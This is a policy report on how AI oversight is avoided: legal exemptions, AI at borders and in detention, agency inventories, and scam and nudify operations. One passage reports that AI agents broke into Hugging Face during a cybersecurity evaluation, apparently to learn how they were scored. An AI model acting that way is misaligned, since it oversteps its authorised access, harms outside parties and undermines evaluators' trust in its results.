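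Civil liberties groups argue that searching a phone reveals far more than searching a suitcase. AI strengthens this argument because software can sort years of messages in minutes. US Customs and Border Protection searched about 47,000 devices in the 2024 financial year, roughly one for every 9,000 arriving travellers. Searches are this rare partly because officers have limited time, and automated analysis would let them search more devices without any change in the law.

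The exception only makes it easier for officials to obtain data. It doesn't authorise every later use of that data or remove constitutional rights throughout the border region. Border agents have extra powers to stop vehicles within 100 miles of the border, but away from checkpoints they still generally need grounds for suspicion.

### AI that stays inside the company

A company can also avoid some oversight by not releasing a system. Most of the AI Act's duties apply when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. Putting a system into service includes a company's "own use", so the Act covers a bank that builds its own hiring software and uses it on applicants.

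The rules for general-purpose models leave a wider gap. They apply to developers that place such models on the market, and Article 3(63) excludes models used before then for "research, development or prototyping activities". Recital 97 narrows the gap by treating a model as released if its developer uses it internally in a way that is essential to a product or affects people's rights. But a developer could use an unreleased model to write code or design experiments for its successor without the rules applying. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to assessing serious risks during development as well.

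Article 2 also excludes pre-release research and testing, and systems that exist solely for scientific research. Lawmakers wanted to protect scientific freedom and innovation, and regulating every failed experiment would be impractical. The pre-release exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Statewatch asks whether authorities could still describe an actual deployment, such as border surveillance, as research.

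California's SB 53, signed in 2025, deals with internal use more directly. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places the fullest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months.

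Suppose a large developer uses a model for a year without releasing it. In California, state officials should receive about four summaries during that year. In the EU, the Act's duties for general-purpose models might not begin until the year ends.

California's advantage is more in information than in control. The developer writes its own plan, the summaries are confidential, and the law gives the state no power to approve or stop internal use. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of this size. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but most of the categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law has its own security exemption.

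Testing an AI system can harm outsiders before its release, although the usual reason for starting oversight only at release is that laboratory experiments can't hurt the public. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them.

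### Staying within the letter of the law

*Red Teaming AI Policy* calls some of this behaviour "avoision", a mixture of avoidance and evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* uses the term for conduct that obeys the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and saves the company money. It sorts the possible routes by which part of the law they exploit:

- Scope. A company arranges its activity so that the law doesn't apply at all. When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar traits that the rules didn't cover.
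- Exemptions. The law applies in general, but the company claims an exception. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exception for scientific research.
- Categories. The company accepts that the law applies but aims for a category with lighter duties. Chrysler designed a car so that American regulators would count it as a light truck.

A company could exploit the Act's scope by keeping a model in-house, or its research exemption by describing commercial work as research. The research exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* warns that data or models developed under it could later end up in products. The open-source exemption is less useful for avoiding oversight of the riskiest systems, because it doesn't apply to high-risk or banned ones.

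The main way to exploit the EU AI Act's risk categories is Article 6(3), which lets a provider decide that its own system isn't high-risk, for instance because the system only prepares work for a human. The provider must document its reasons and register the system, and it can't use this exemption if the system profiles people. The 2026 amendments removed the provider's summary of its reasons from the register entry, which makes a doubtful decision harder for outsiders to spot.

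The taxonomy mostly describes what companies might do. Its examples come from whaling and cars because in 2025 it was too early for much evidence of how companies were responding to the Act. The taxonomy also fits governments badly. A border agency that uses an exception lawmakers wrote for it is doing what the law intended. A police force that labelled an ordinary investigation "national security" would be a better example of avoision.

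Using an exemption is usually much cheaper than moving abroad. The company keeps its staff, premises and customers, so the costs that kept most factories in place hardly matter. Its main risk is that a regulator will reject its interpretation. Suppose a company could save €400,000 by classifying a doubtful system as low-risk, but would be fined €5 million if caught. With a 5 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine is €250,000, which is less than the company saves. At 10 percent, the expected fine rises to €500,000 and exceeds the savings. For companies using these routes, the likelihood of inspection at home may matter more than how lax the rules are abroad.

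## AI at borders, in detention and in states with few checks

Exemptions let border, immigration and security agencies use risky AI. Their systems have ranged from a lie detector that never got past a trial to a face recognition app that American officers have used more than 100,000 times.

### European borders and camps

iBorderCtrl, a €4.5 million research project that the EU funded from 2016 to 2019, developed a lie detector for border checks. A traveller answered questions from an animated border guard over a webcam, while software looked for small facial movements that supposedly reveal lying. The developers tried it with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. In an earlier laboratory test with 32 people, the software was right about three-quarters of the time. A reporter for The Intercept who tried it in 2019 answered 16 questions honestly, and the system labelled four of the answers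 false.

That accuracy is far too low for a border, where most people tell the truth. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 travellers lie. A system that is right 75 percent of the time would flag 750 of them and 24,750 honest travellers, so 97 percent of the people it flagged would be honest. No EU country appears to have adopted iBorderCtrl for regular checks.

The systems in Greek asylum camps are in daily use. After fire destroyed the Moria camp on Lesbos in 2020, the government opened new camps on the Aegean islands with EU money. One system, Centaur, uses cameras, drones and algorithms to alert a control room in Athens to possible trouble. Another, Hyperion, controls entry with fingerprint checks on residents, employees and aid workers. Officials say the technology keeps residents safe, which is a reasonable aim after the Moria fire.

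In April 2024 Greece's data protection regulator fined the migration ministry €175,000 over the two systems, Computer Weekly reported. In its statement, *Ministry of Migration and Asylum receives administrative fine*, the regulator criticised the ministry for failing to cooperate and for "substantially incomplete" assessments of the privacy risks. Homo Digitalis, one of the groups that had complained, says in *Data Rights Violations in the Samos CCAC* (2025) that the fine is the largest ever on a Greek public body. But the complaint dated from 2022, and the fine did not shut the systems down. The regulator acted under the GDPR, which has no exemption for asylum camps comparable to the exemptions that border agencies won in the AI Act.

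Frontex, the EU's border agency, operates surveillance planes and drones. It also runs the central unit for ETIAS, the new travel permit scheme, and will help set the risk indicators that the scheme's software uses to screen applications. The Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, records the faces and fingerprints of short-stay visitors from outside the EU. Since 2017, Germany's asylum office has used software that analyses recordings of applicants' speech to estimate where they come from.

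### Immigration enforcement in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people inside the country, while Customs and Border Protection (CBP) works mainly at the border. Both belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted more than 200 active AI uses in the department's January inventory, almost 37 percent more than six months earlier, and found that ICE had added 25.

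The best-documented case is Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app. An officer photographs someone's face or fingerprints with a phone, and CBP's systems look for possible matches in government records. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* gives the start date as 20 May 2025 and the expected benefits as faster identification for immigration enforcement, investigations and the protection of victims. It lists testing, the impact assessment, monitoring and an appeal process as "in progress", although officers were already using the app.

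According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, which summarises an internal privacy document from February 2025, people may not refuse a scan. The government keeps the images for 15 years even if they match nobody, and officers may scan citizens as well as foreigners. The project also cites a WIRED report that the Department of Homeland Security approved the app after dismantling its central privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on face recognition. The department did not need a new exemption from Congress to deploy the app.

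A court case in Oregon gives the fullest account of how officers use these tools. In October 2025 ICE arrested a woman, identified in court as M-J-M-A-, in Woodburn, a farming town more than 200 miles from the nearest land border. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that an officer photographed her and ICE's facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, returned a "similar person", but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned someone else. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, which appears to describe the same arrest, reports that both names were wrong and that ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status.

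Officers had chosen the area with help from another app, ELITE, supplied by the data company Palantir. One officer compared it to Google Maps. It shows people with an "immigration nexus", which can mean any past contact with the immigration authorities and can include people who have since become citizens. An officer testified that its leads were generally not accurate. Another said the team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, so the quota may have contributed as much to careless use as the software did.

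The judge found in February 2026 that ICE had probably made unlawful arrests. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, the resulting order bars officers in Oregon from arresting people without a warrant unless they first assess whether the person is likely to escape. The order doesn't restrict either app, and the government has appealed.

ICE has dropped at least one controversial tool, the "Hurricane Score", which it began using in February 2019 to rate from one to five how likely people were to disappear while awaiting a decision on their case. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the inventory's July update listed the tool as retired. The same update moved ICE's licence plate reader from operational use back to "pilot", a status with lighter duties, and deleted the information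 about its safeguards. It also showed that ICE had used a translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before that use appeared in the public inventory.

Records also move between these systems. Court documents from Maine show how ICE's information about a person can reach the officers who screen travellers at the border (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*). Someone ICE records in a street encounter could therefore face extra questions at an airport later.

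### Britain's tool for choosing immigration cases

Britain's Home Office has used a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) since 2019–20. It searches the department's records and recommends whom officials should consider next for a particular step, such as enforcement action against adults or children, according to Eastern Eye. The campaign group Privacy International learned how the tool works only after a year of information requests and a complaint to the data protection regulator. Even then, the Home Office would not list all the decisions the tool influences, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*.

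Whether IPIC counts as AI is debatable. The Home Office told the regulator, the ICO, that the tool applies written business rules, "is not trained" on data and only makes recommendations, which staff can accept or reject. For a person whose case it prioritises, whether the tool is AI matters less than whether the official really considers the case. The Guardian reported in 2024 that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one, which, if so, makes accepting easier for an official with a long queue.

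In August 2025 Privacy International filed a formal complaint about IPIC and a second tool, which helps officials review whether migrants should keep wearing electronic tags. The group argues in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) that migrants cannot challenge a process they don't know about. The Home Office defends the tools on grounds of efficiency. It could easily test this by having officials review a random sample of cases without seeing the tools' recommendations and comparing the results, but it has not published such a comparison.

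The Home Office has published an evaluation of two other tools, which help staff decide asylum claims. One summarises interview transcripts and the other searches policy documents about applicants' home countries. The summaries saved an average of 23 minutes a case, which would free about 19,000 hours over 50,000 cases. Asylum seekers could benefit too, since many wait more than a year for a decision. But 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the department removed them from the pilot. EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making* notes that the evaluation recommended larger trials before full use.

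### Detention and prisons

ICE's Risk Classification Assessment helps officers decide whether to detain someone during an immigration case. It is a rule-based tool, meaning that officials chose how much weight to give factors such as criminal convictions and family ties, rather than having software learn the weights from data. It rated each person's danger to the public and risk of fleeing, then recommended detention or release. In 2017 ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release.

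According to figures in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a lawsuit that civil liberties lawyers brought in 2020, ICE's New York office released about 47 percent of the people its risk assessment tool rated as low-risk between 2013 and June 2017. From then until September 2019, it released about 3 percent. In March 2020, a federal judge ordered the office to end its blanket denial of release.

The software change probably does not account for the whole fall. President Trump had ordered wider use of detention in January 2017, and officers could have released fewer people even with the old version. But the episode shows how a government can build a policy into a tool that still looks like an individual assessment, because the software kept producing low-risk ratings that hardly affected who was released.

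Prisoners also have little say over the systems that monitor them. Securus, which provides phone services to American prisons, has built AI models that search calls for signs of planned crimes. MIT Technology Review reported in December 2025 that the company had trained one of them on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. Prisoners know that the company records their calls, but they can't choose another provider. The data also includes the relatives they call, who have committed no crime.

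Securus says its monitoring has disrupted human trafficking and gang activity, but it gave the magazine no examples of crimes that the new models had uncovered. In October 2025 the Federal Communications Commission voted to let phone companies recover some security costs through call prices, so prisoners and their families may pay for the surveillance.

### Facial recognition and autocracies

The weakest oversight is in countries where courts and newspapers cannot challenge the police. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compiled international AI deals from 2008 to 2021 and classified the buyers' countries by how democratic they were. Chinese companies made 201 deals for facial recognition and American companies 128.

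Autocracies and weak democracies were disproportionately likely to buy facial recognition from China. Chinese exports of other advanced technologies didn't show this pattern, so it probably wasn't just because these countries bought most of their technology from China. American exports of AI didn't show it either. Countries were also more likely to buy facial recognition from China in years when they had domestic unrest, which suggests that some governments wanted it for political control.

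The four researchers' earlier paper, *AI-tocracy* (2023), found the same connection inside China. They matched 9,267 episodes of unrest with almost 3 million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. The researchers also tested whether the technology reduced protest. People protest more in good weather, but good weather increased protests less where police had already bought more of the technology.

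These findings are good evidence that governments facing few checks buy surveillance AI for purposes that stronger courts might forbid. They are weaker evidence that regulation elsewhere pushed the technology there. The sales may also reflect Chinese suppliers' large home market, their experience with police contracts, and possibly cheaper equipment or loans. The study also counts deals, so a camera network for a capital city may count the same as a small trial.

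Democracies use a lot of surveillance AI too. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) that at least 75 of 176 countries used it, including 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. A country's lack of oversight is therefore a poor guide to whether it has these systems. The gap doesn't mean that democracies are keener on surveillance, because rich countries can afford more technology and their journalists report more of it.

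Amnesty International reported in 2020 that firms from France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold surveillance technology, including emotion recognition software, to Chinese customers. These sales happened before the AI Act restricted such tools in Europe, so the Act can't have caused them.

### What American agencies report

US agencies must mark which of their uses in the federal AI inventory are "high-impact" under the White House's rules. This allows a broader comparison to test whether risky AI is concentrated at borders, which individual systems can't show. The percentages below are calculated from the 2025 figures in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*.

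| Agency | AI uses reported | High-impact | Share high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| All 41 agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

Almost half of the high-impact federal AI uses are at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. These uses include software that summarises clinical records and a voice assistant for the department's call centre, according to Government Executive (2026). Veterans have votes, lawyers and strong support in Congress, so by this count the riskiest federal AI is not concentrated among people who lack political and legal support.

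AI use in policing outside immigration is also growing quickly. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that ICE's total nearly doubled in a year to 51 uses. The FBI, part of the Justice Department, went from 19 to 50 over the same period, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. DHS reported only 35 of the 130 high-impact uses that agencies classed as law enforcement.

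Agencies choose their own labels, and the health department's count of two high-impact uses out of 447 is hard to believe. White House rules presume that certain uses, such as face recognition by law enforcement, are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular system is not. In January 2026, DHS did this for 46 active uses and kept the label for 51, so it downgraded about 47 percent. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 such downgrades across government. The other agencies therefore downgraded 64 uses and kept the label for 390, a rate of about 14 percent.

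The comparison is rough because the DHS count covers only active uses, and other agencies may have labelled a system "not high-impact" without recording a downgrade. Still, the gap is large. If DHS had kept the high-impact label on all 46, its high-impact share would have been about 42 percent instead of 23.

ELITE was one of the 46. A use is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a significant decision, and DHS reasoned that the app only produces addresses in a standard format. In Oregon, officers used its map to choose where to look for people to arrest. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the officers still decided whom to stop. The test itself is the problem, because almost any tool that advises a human can fall outside it. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called the definition "extremely narrow".

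Waivers have hardly mattered so far. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found only one in use after the April 2026 deadline. It covered a document search tool at a nuclear weapons laboratory, and the tool wasn't high-impact. An agency that can relabel a system has little need to ask for a waiver, which it would have to report.

Missing safeguards were common everywhere before that deadline. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. Only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses had an established appeal process on record, though AI Analytics warns that a blank field doesn't prove a safeguard is absent. Veterans Affairs, the department with the most high-impact uses, then filled in the fields for its 90 deployed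 ones. Homeland Security and Justice, the two departments with the most law enforcement, missed the deadline, and Homeland Security's update came about three months late.

The inventory excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and the Justice Department withheld some law enforcement information. Readers can therefore use it to compare immigration enforcement with other civilian work, but not to determine how much risky AI the national security exemption covers.

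### Which came first, borders or ordinary policing?

Four of the main technologies were used elsewhere before they appeared at borders and in camps, the reverse of the order that Petra Molnar's forecast implies.

| Technology | Earlier use elsewhere | Use on migrants or travellers |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition by police | Crowd at the Super Bowl in Florida, 2001 | ICE officers' phones, 2025 |
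| Risk scores for detention | American criminal courts, 1960s | ICE's risk assessment, 2013 |
| Electronic tags | American criminal courts, 1983 | American immigration cases, 2004 |
| Automated lie detection | British benefit claimants, 2007 | iBorderCtrl, about 2018 |

The early versions were much cruder, and four technologies are not a representative sample. But critics of border technology mention these four most often, so if governments commonly used such tools at borders first, that pattern should have appeared here. The other people who encountered these tools early were criminal defendants and benefit claimants, who also had little power to refuse. This suggests a broader version of Molnar's argument, that governments first try such tools on people who depend on the government, whether at the border or elsewhere.

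Some systems built for immigration work are later used for other purposes. Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, began in 2003 to help decide which country should handle an asylum claim. In 2015, police gained access to it to investigate serious crimes and terrorism.

Face recognition in the United States is following a similar path, from the border to local police. CBP used it to compare travellers' faces with their documents at ports of entry, then in 2025 let ICE officers use its matching systems on the street. That November, 404 Media reported that CBP had released an app for local police who help enforce immigration law. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) describes a plan to give the tool to thousands more officers, and it could reach over 1,000 local agencies. The stated purpose is still immigration enforcement, but the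 local officers who receive the tool also police the general public.

In another case, the purpose has changed. Cushing (2026), in *border patrol*, discusses a 404 Media investigation of Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass leads to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of a specific crime.

### Work that only states do

Much of the clustering at borders is due to the work done there rather than to weak oversight. Only governments check passports, grant asylum and deport people, so tools for these jobs will be at borders however strict the law is. Some of these tools also work well. CBP says that comparing faces with travel documents has caught roughly 2,000 impostors among more than 500 million travellers. That is about one in 250,000, too few for officers to find easily by eye. The software also has a well-defined task, checking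 whether the traveller matches the passport.

A fairer test compares immigration officers and ordinary police doing the same job, such as identifying a stranger. In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. He was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges. He says in a lawsuit that the department's policy treated a match only as a lead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). ICE reportedly treats a match from Mobile Fortify as definitive. The technology is much the same, but the police department had a stricter written standard, even if its detective allegedly ignored it.

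The difference in rules therefore seems to affect how officers use a tool more than where it first appears. The timing of the American expansion fits this too. The White House applies the same rules on high-impact AI to immigration as to other civilian agencies, so those rules can't explain why ICE grew so fast. Congress gave ICE about $75 billion in July 2025, and the administration wanted many more arrests. Money and political demand account for most of the growth, while weak checks help explain why officers were using the app on the street before its safeguards were ready.

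### Cases where courts and regulators intervened

Few legal challenges have ended the use of a system. One did so in Britain, where the Home Office had used a tool since 2015 to sort visa applications into green, amber and red, partly by nationality. It dropped the tool in August 2020, shortly before a court was due to hear the challenge from the migrants' rights group JCWI and the legal campaign group Foxglove. Because the case never reached a judgment, it set no precedent against later tools. EIN (2025) argues that the use of algorithms in British immigration has since expanded and become harder to see.

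In Germany, the asylum office routinely copied data from the phones of applicants without passports and used software to look for clues to their origin. In February 2023 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the office must first consider less intrusive methods. The ruling stopped the routine searches but still allowed the office to use the software when other methods fail. In Britain, the data protection regulator found in 2024 that the Home Office had not properly assessed the privacy risks of tracking migrants with GPS tags. By then the pilot, which covered up to 600 people, had already ended.

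American challenges to Mobile Fortify are at an earlier stage. Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026 over its immigration raids. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*, their complaint alleges that officers may scan people without individual reason to suspect them. The judge set 17 November for a ruling on whether to dismiss the case, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*.

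Suing immigration officers can be harder than suing local police. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's case against the Kentucky detective go ahead, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI match. Osorio could seek damages because a federal statute lets people sue state and local officers who violate their constitutional rights, but no equivalent statute covers federal officers. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the US Supreme Court refused to let an innkeeper seek damages under the constitution from a Border Patrol agent accused of excessive force. Someone ICE wrongly arrests after a face match can sometimes sue the government, but would find it much harder to hold the officer personally liable.

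## Fraud and sexual deepfake services run from weakly policed places

A gang that cheats Australian pensioners online breaks Australian law wherever it works from. An exemption or a lighter AI law wouldn't help it, because it never intended to comply. It has no brand to protect, doesn't want lawful access to the Australian market and owns little equipment, so most of the reasons factories stayed in place hardly apply. If Nussbaum is right that AI will follow money laundering offshore, this kind of fraud should move first.

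### What a criminal operator pays for

A gang with victims online earns about the same from any country with good internet. When it compares locations, it therefore cares mainly about

cost of a location = bribes + chance of a raid × loss in a raid

In an invented example, a large fraud compound would lose $20 million in a raid. In a well-policed country with a 40 percent chance of a raid each year, its expected annual loss is $8 million. In a zone where officials protect it, the chance falls to 5 percent, so the expected loss is $6 million even with $5 million in bribes, and its operators choose the zone. A six-person cell in a rented house would lose perhaps $50,000 in a raid. Its expected loss in the well-policed country is only $20,000, too little to justify moving or paying a large bribe.

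The evidence fits this claim fairly well. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a study of scam centres in four world regions for the research organisation Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), found that big, conspicuous centres depend on protection from senior politicians or soldiers, while small ones work from flats, hotels and villas almost anywhere. Nigerian fraud networks, however, run cells of up to six people in Cape Town and Johannesburg. South Africa doesn't have the weakest police, but its fast internet and good banks attract these networks, and victims are less suspicious of sending money there than to Nigeria.

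### Compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos

Scam compounds are guarded sites where workers defraud people by phone and online, often through fake romances or investments. According to Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, the UN human rights office cites estimates that such operations take in about $64 billion a year worldwide. An estimated $43.8 billion of that is taken in the Mekong region, which includes Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. The region has about three-quarters of the known compounds and at least 300,000 workers. Traffickers brought many of these workers there with false job offers.

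These totals are rough, since about 70 percent of victims never report the crime.

KK Park, in the Myanmar border town of Myawaddy, covered 210 hectares and held about 30,000 people in November 2024. A militia tied to Myanmar's army controls the area. Six companies each managed part of the site and rented or sold space to scam groups. The landlords therefore had a lot of money invested in buildings, but a group that rented could leave with its laptops and list of victims.

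Researchers have identified more than 200 scam compounds in Cambodia, some in former hotels. In Laos, the industry was concentrated in the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone. Governments create special economic zones to attract investors with lighter taxes and rules, and Amerhauser and Goodwin say police may have limited access to them. Foreign workers who come and go also attract little notice there. But Laos's national police have reportedly helped guard the Golden Triangle zone, so "weakly policed" doesn't quite describe it.

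AI is one of several tools in this business. Amerhauser and Goodwin list instant translation, deepfakes, cloned voices and forged documents. According to JURIST's *UNODC report reveals Asian crime syndicates exploit advanced tech* (2024), an analyst at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) said generative AI had opened the business to criminal groups that previously lacked the technical skills. Lucente points out that nobody has systematic evidence of how widely criminals use these tools or how much they gain from them.

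Gangs' recruitment suggests that AI has not yet replaced many of their workers. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) reports that UNODC's July 2026 assessment found job advertisements aimed at speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and other European languages. Gangs would have little need for these speakers if software could handle all the conversations. If software eventually can, a gang could operate without the compound, which is the hardest part of the business to hide and move.

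### Where the scammers went after the crackdowns

Many of the Chinese-led groups in the region had already moved once after crackdowns in China, and they have faced a series of new crackdowns since 2023.

- In 2023, under pressure from China, authorities and armed groups in northern Myanmar handed over tens of thousands of suspects.
- The Philippines announced a ban in July 2024 on its licensed offshore gambling companies, which scam centres had used as fronts. People have since registered similar companies in Sri Lanka.
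- By January 2026 Myanmar's army and its allies had destroyed almost all of KK Park. New compounds have appeared further inland.
- Cambodia arrested Chen Zhi, the head of a conglomerate called Prince Group, in January 2026. Some compounds closed, while others kept recruiting, moved into ordinary offices and housing, or went abroad.

Laos now has small compounds in its capital and in Khammouane province as well as in the Golden Triangle zone.

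Some of these crackdowns may not have been serious. Amerhauser and Goodwin describe the Myanmar army's November 2025 attack as political theatre, because a militia allied with the army ran the area and no real police operation followed. One theory is that the army wanted a larger share of the profits.

Scam operations within Myanmar and Cambodia seem to have relocated, since some closed and similar ones soon opened nearby. The spread to other continents is harder to interpret. In December 2024 Nigeria's financial crimes agency arrested 792 people in one Lagos building, including 148 Chinese and 40 Filipino nationals. An expert told Amerhauser and Goodwin that the Philippine ban might have pushed some of them out, but Nigerian scam houses had been multiplying since 2020. In the Pacific state of Palau, 21 people at a hotel that police raided in January 2025 had been on its staff list since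 2023 or earlier, before the Philippines announced its ban.

Benedikt Hofmann of UNODC described the gangs' expansion abroad as partly natural growth and partly "a hedging against future risks", in a statement carried by Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*. Hedging here means opening branches abroad before they had to leave.

Total scam losses seem to have risen, whereas they should have stayed roughly level if crackdowns had only moved the industry around. UNODC (2024) estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023. UNODC's estimate for 2025 is $88 billion to $114 billion, although it includes Australia and New Zealand and may rest on different methods. The increase is too large for relocation to explain, and about three-quarters of known compounds were still in the Mekong region in early 2026. Most of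 the spread to other continents was therefore probably new growth, which the crackdowns may have accelerated. Police could test this by recording where the managers they arrest worked before.

The compounds were not a response to AI rules, but they show how illegal online businesses choose a location. The same gangs are also moving into other uses of AI. Fortune (2026) reports UNODC's finding that East Asian syndicates use deepfakes for sexual extortion.

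### Who runs nudify services

Nudify services use AI to turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found 181 such websites in March 2026, which together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month. In 2023 the research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors in a month to 34 providers. The audience has probably grown, but the two lists are too different to show by how much.

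Operators of these sites tend to hide rather than move somewhere remote. Four-fifths of the web addresses have hidden owners. ISD could identify only 14 companies, registered in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. None was registered solely in a country with transparent ownership rules. One of the busiest sites has an English company with an address in Norwich and another company in Belize, and its terms of service are under Estonian law. This resembles the chain of companies Nussbaum imagined, except that two of the three countries are well governed. An English company probably makes it easier to take payments.

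The sites also rely on large American companies. Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, serves 104 of the 181. ISD says there is no evidence that such providers know what these customers do.

The largest burst of requests for such images that ISD recorded was aimed at Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, which operates openly. From November 2025 to March 2026, people posted about 428,000 requests on the social network X for Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. xAI limited image editing to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards on 14 January. Requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling them. Some of the fall may reflect fading publicity. Still, xAI has a brand to protect and regulators who can find it, and it changed its product within weeks.

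### Traffic after lawsuits, blocks and new laws

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024. By February 2026, 11 of the sites had shut down, at least in California, and two defendants had settled (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). The city expected to win by default against three other defendants, who hadn't defended the case.

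The industry as a whole did not shrink over that period. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier. Visits to one well-known site more than doubled, but the figures don't show whether users switched to it from sites that had closed or it simply became more popular. Closing a site also achieves less than it seems to, because many operators run several. Among the 28 sites it examined closely, ISD found at least 12 groups of sites that each appeared to share an operator.

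In May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish fake sexual images of people without their consent. The law doesn't ban the tools that make these images, so steady traffic to them is weak evidence that the law is failing. Minnesota has gone further with a law against nudify tools. Elon Musk is challenging it in court, but a judge ruled against him in September 2026, partly because he had waited almost three months to sue, according to Masnick and Moody in *nudification*.

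Britain has required sites with pornography to check users' ages since July 2025. On 1 April 2026, 163 of ISD's 181 sites were still reachable from the UK, and only two of them had a real age check.

Australia has had the clearest results. Its regulator, eSafety, ordered a nudifying service with 50,000 Australian visits a month to introduce age checks within 14 days. The service and two related ones instead blocked Australian users, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*. The seven most popular services there have now all withdrawn, complied or promised to comply. eSafety could have sought penalties of up to A$49.5 million, and could have told search engines to remove a service from their results.

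Those seven services had received hundreds of thousands of Australian visits a month. The regulator hasn't published total traffic since, so we can't rule out that some users went to smaller sites. Age checks keep children off a service, but an adult who passes can still make fake nudes of a colleague.

The UK regulator, Ofcom, fined the British company Itai Tech for lacking age checks, and a week later the company's three sites withdrew from Australia, according to The Standard's *Sites allowing AI generated child abuse images taken offline in Australia*. The sites later returned to Australia under new owners, with age checks. Itai Tech is also one of the defendants that San Francisco expects to beat by default. The company was based in a country with an active regulator, which reached it more easily than an American court did.

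### Hosting, app stores, payments and extradition

A technical provider can close a site by withdrawing its service. MrDeepFakes, a sexual deepfake site with more than 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025 after a "critical service provider" dropped it and it lost data, as *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) recounts. Most sites are better prepared, and ISD warns that operators can switch providers quickly, so one company's refusal achieves little unless others refuse too. Nobody has yet tried an industry-wide refusal. Operators also don't depend on an AI company that could cut them off, because open-weight models are free to copy.

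Seizing web addresses is quicker than finding the sites' owners, but it leaves the owners free to start again. Manhattan prosecutors took 12 deepfake sites offline in September 2026, after one victim complained. They had charged nobody and acknowledged that many more sites were operating, according to *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026).

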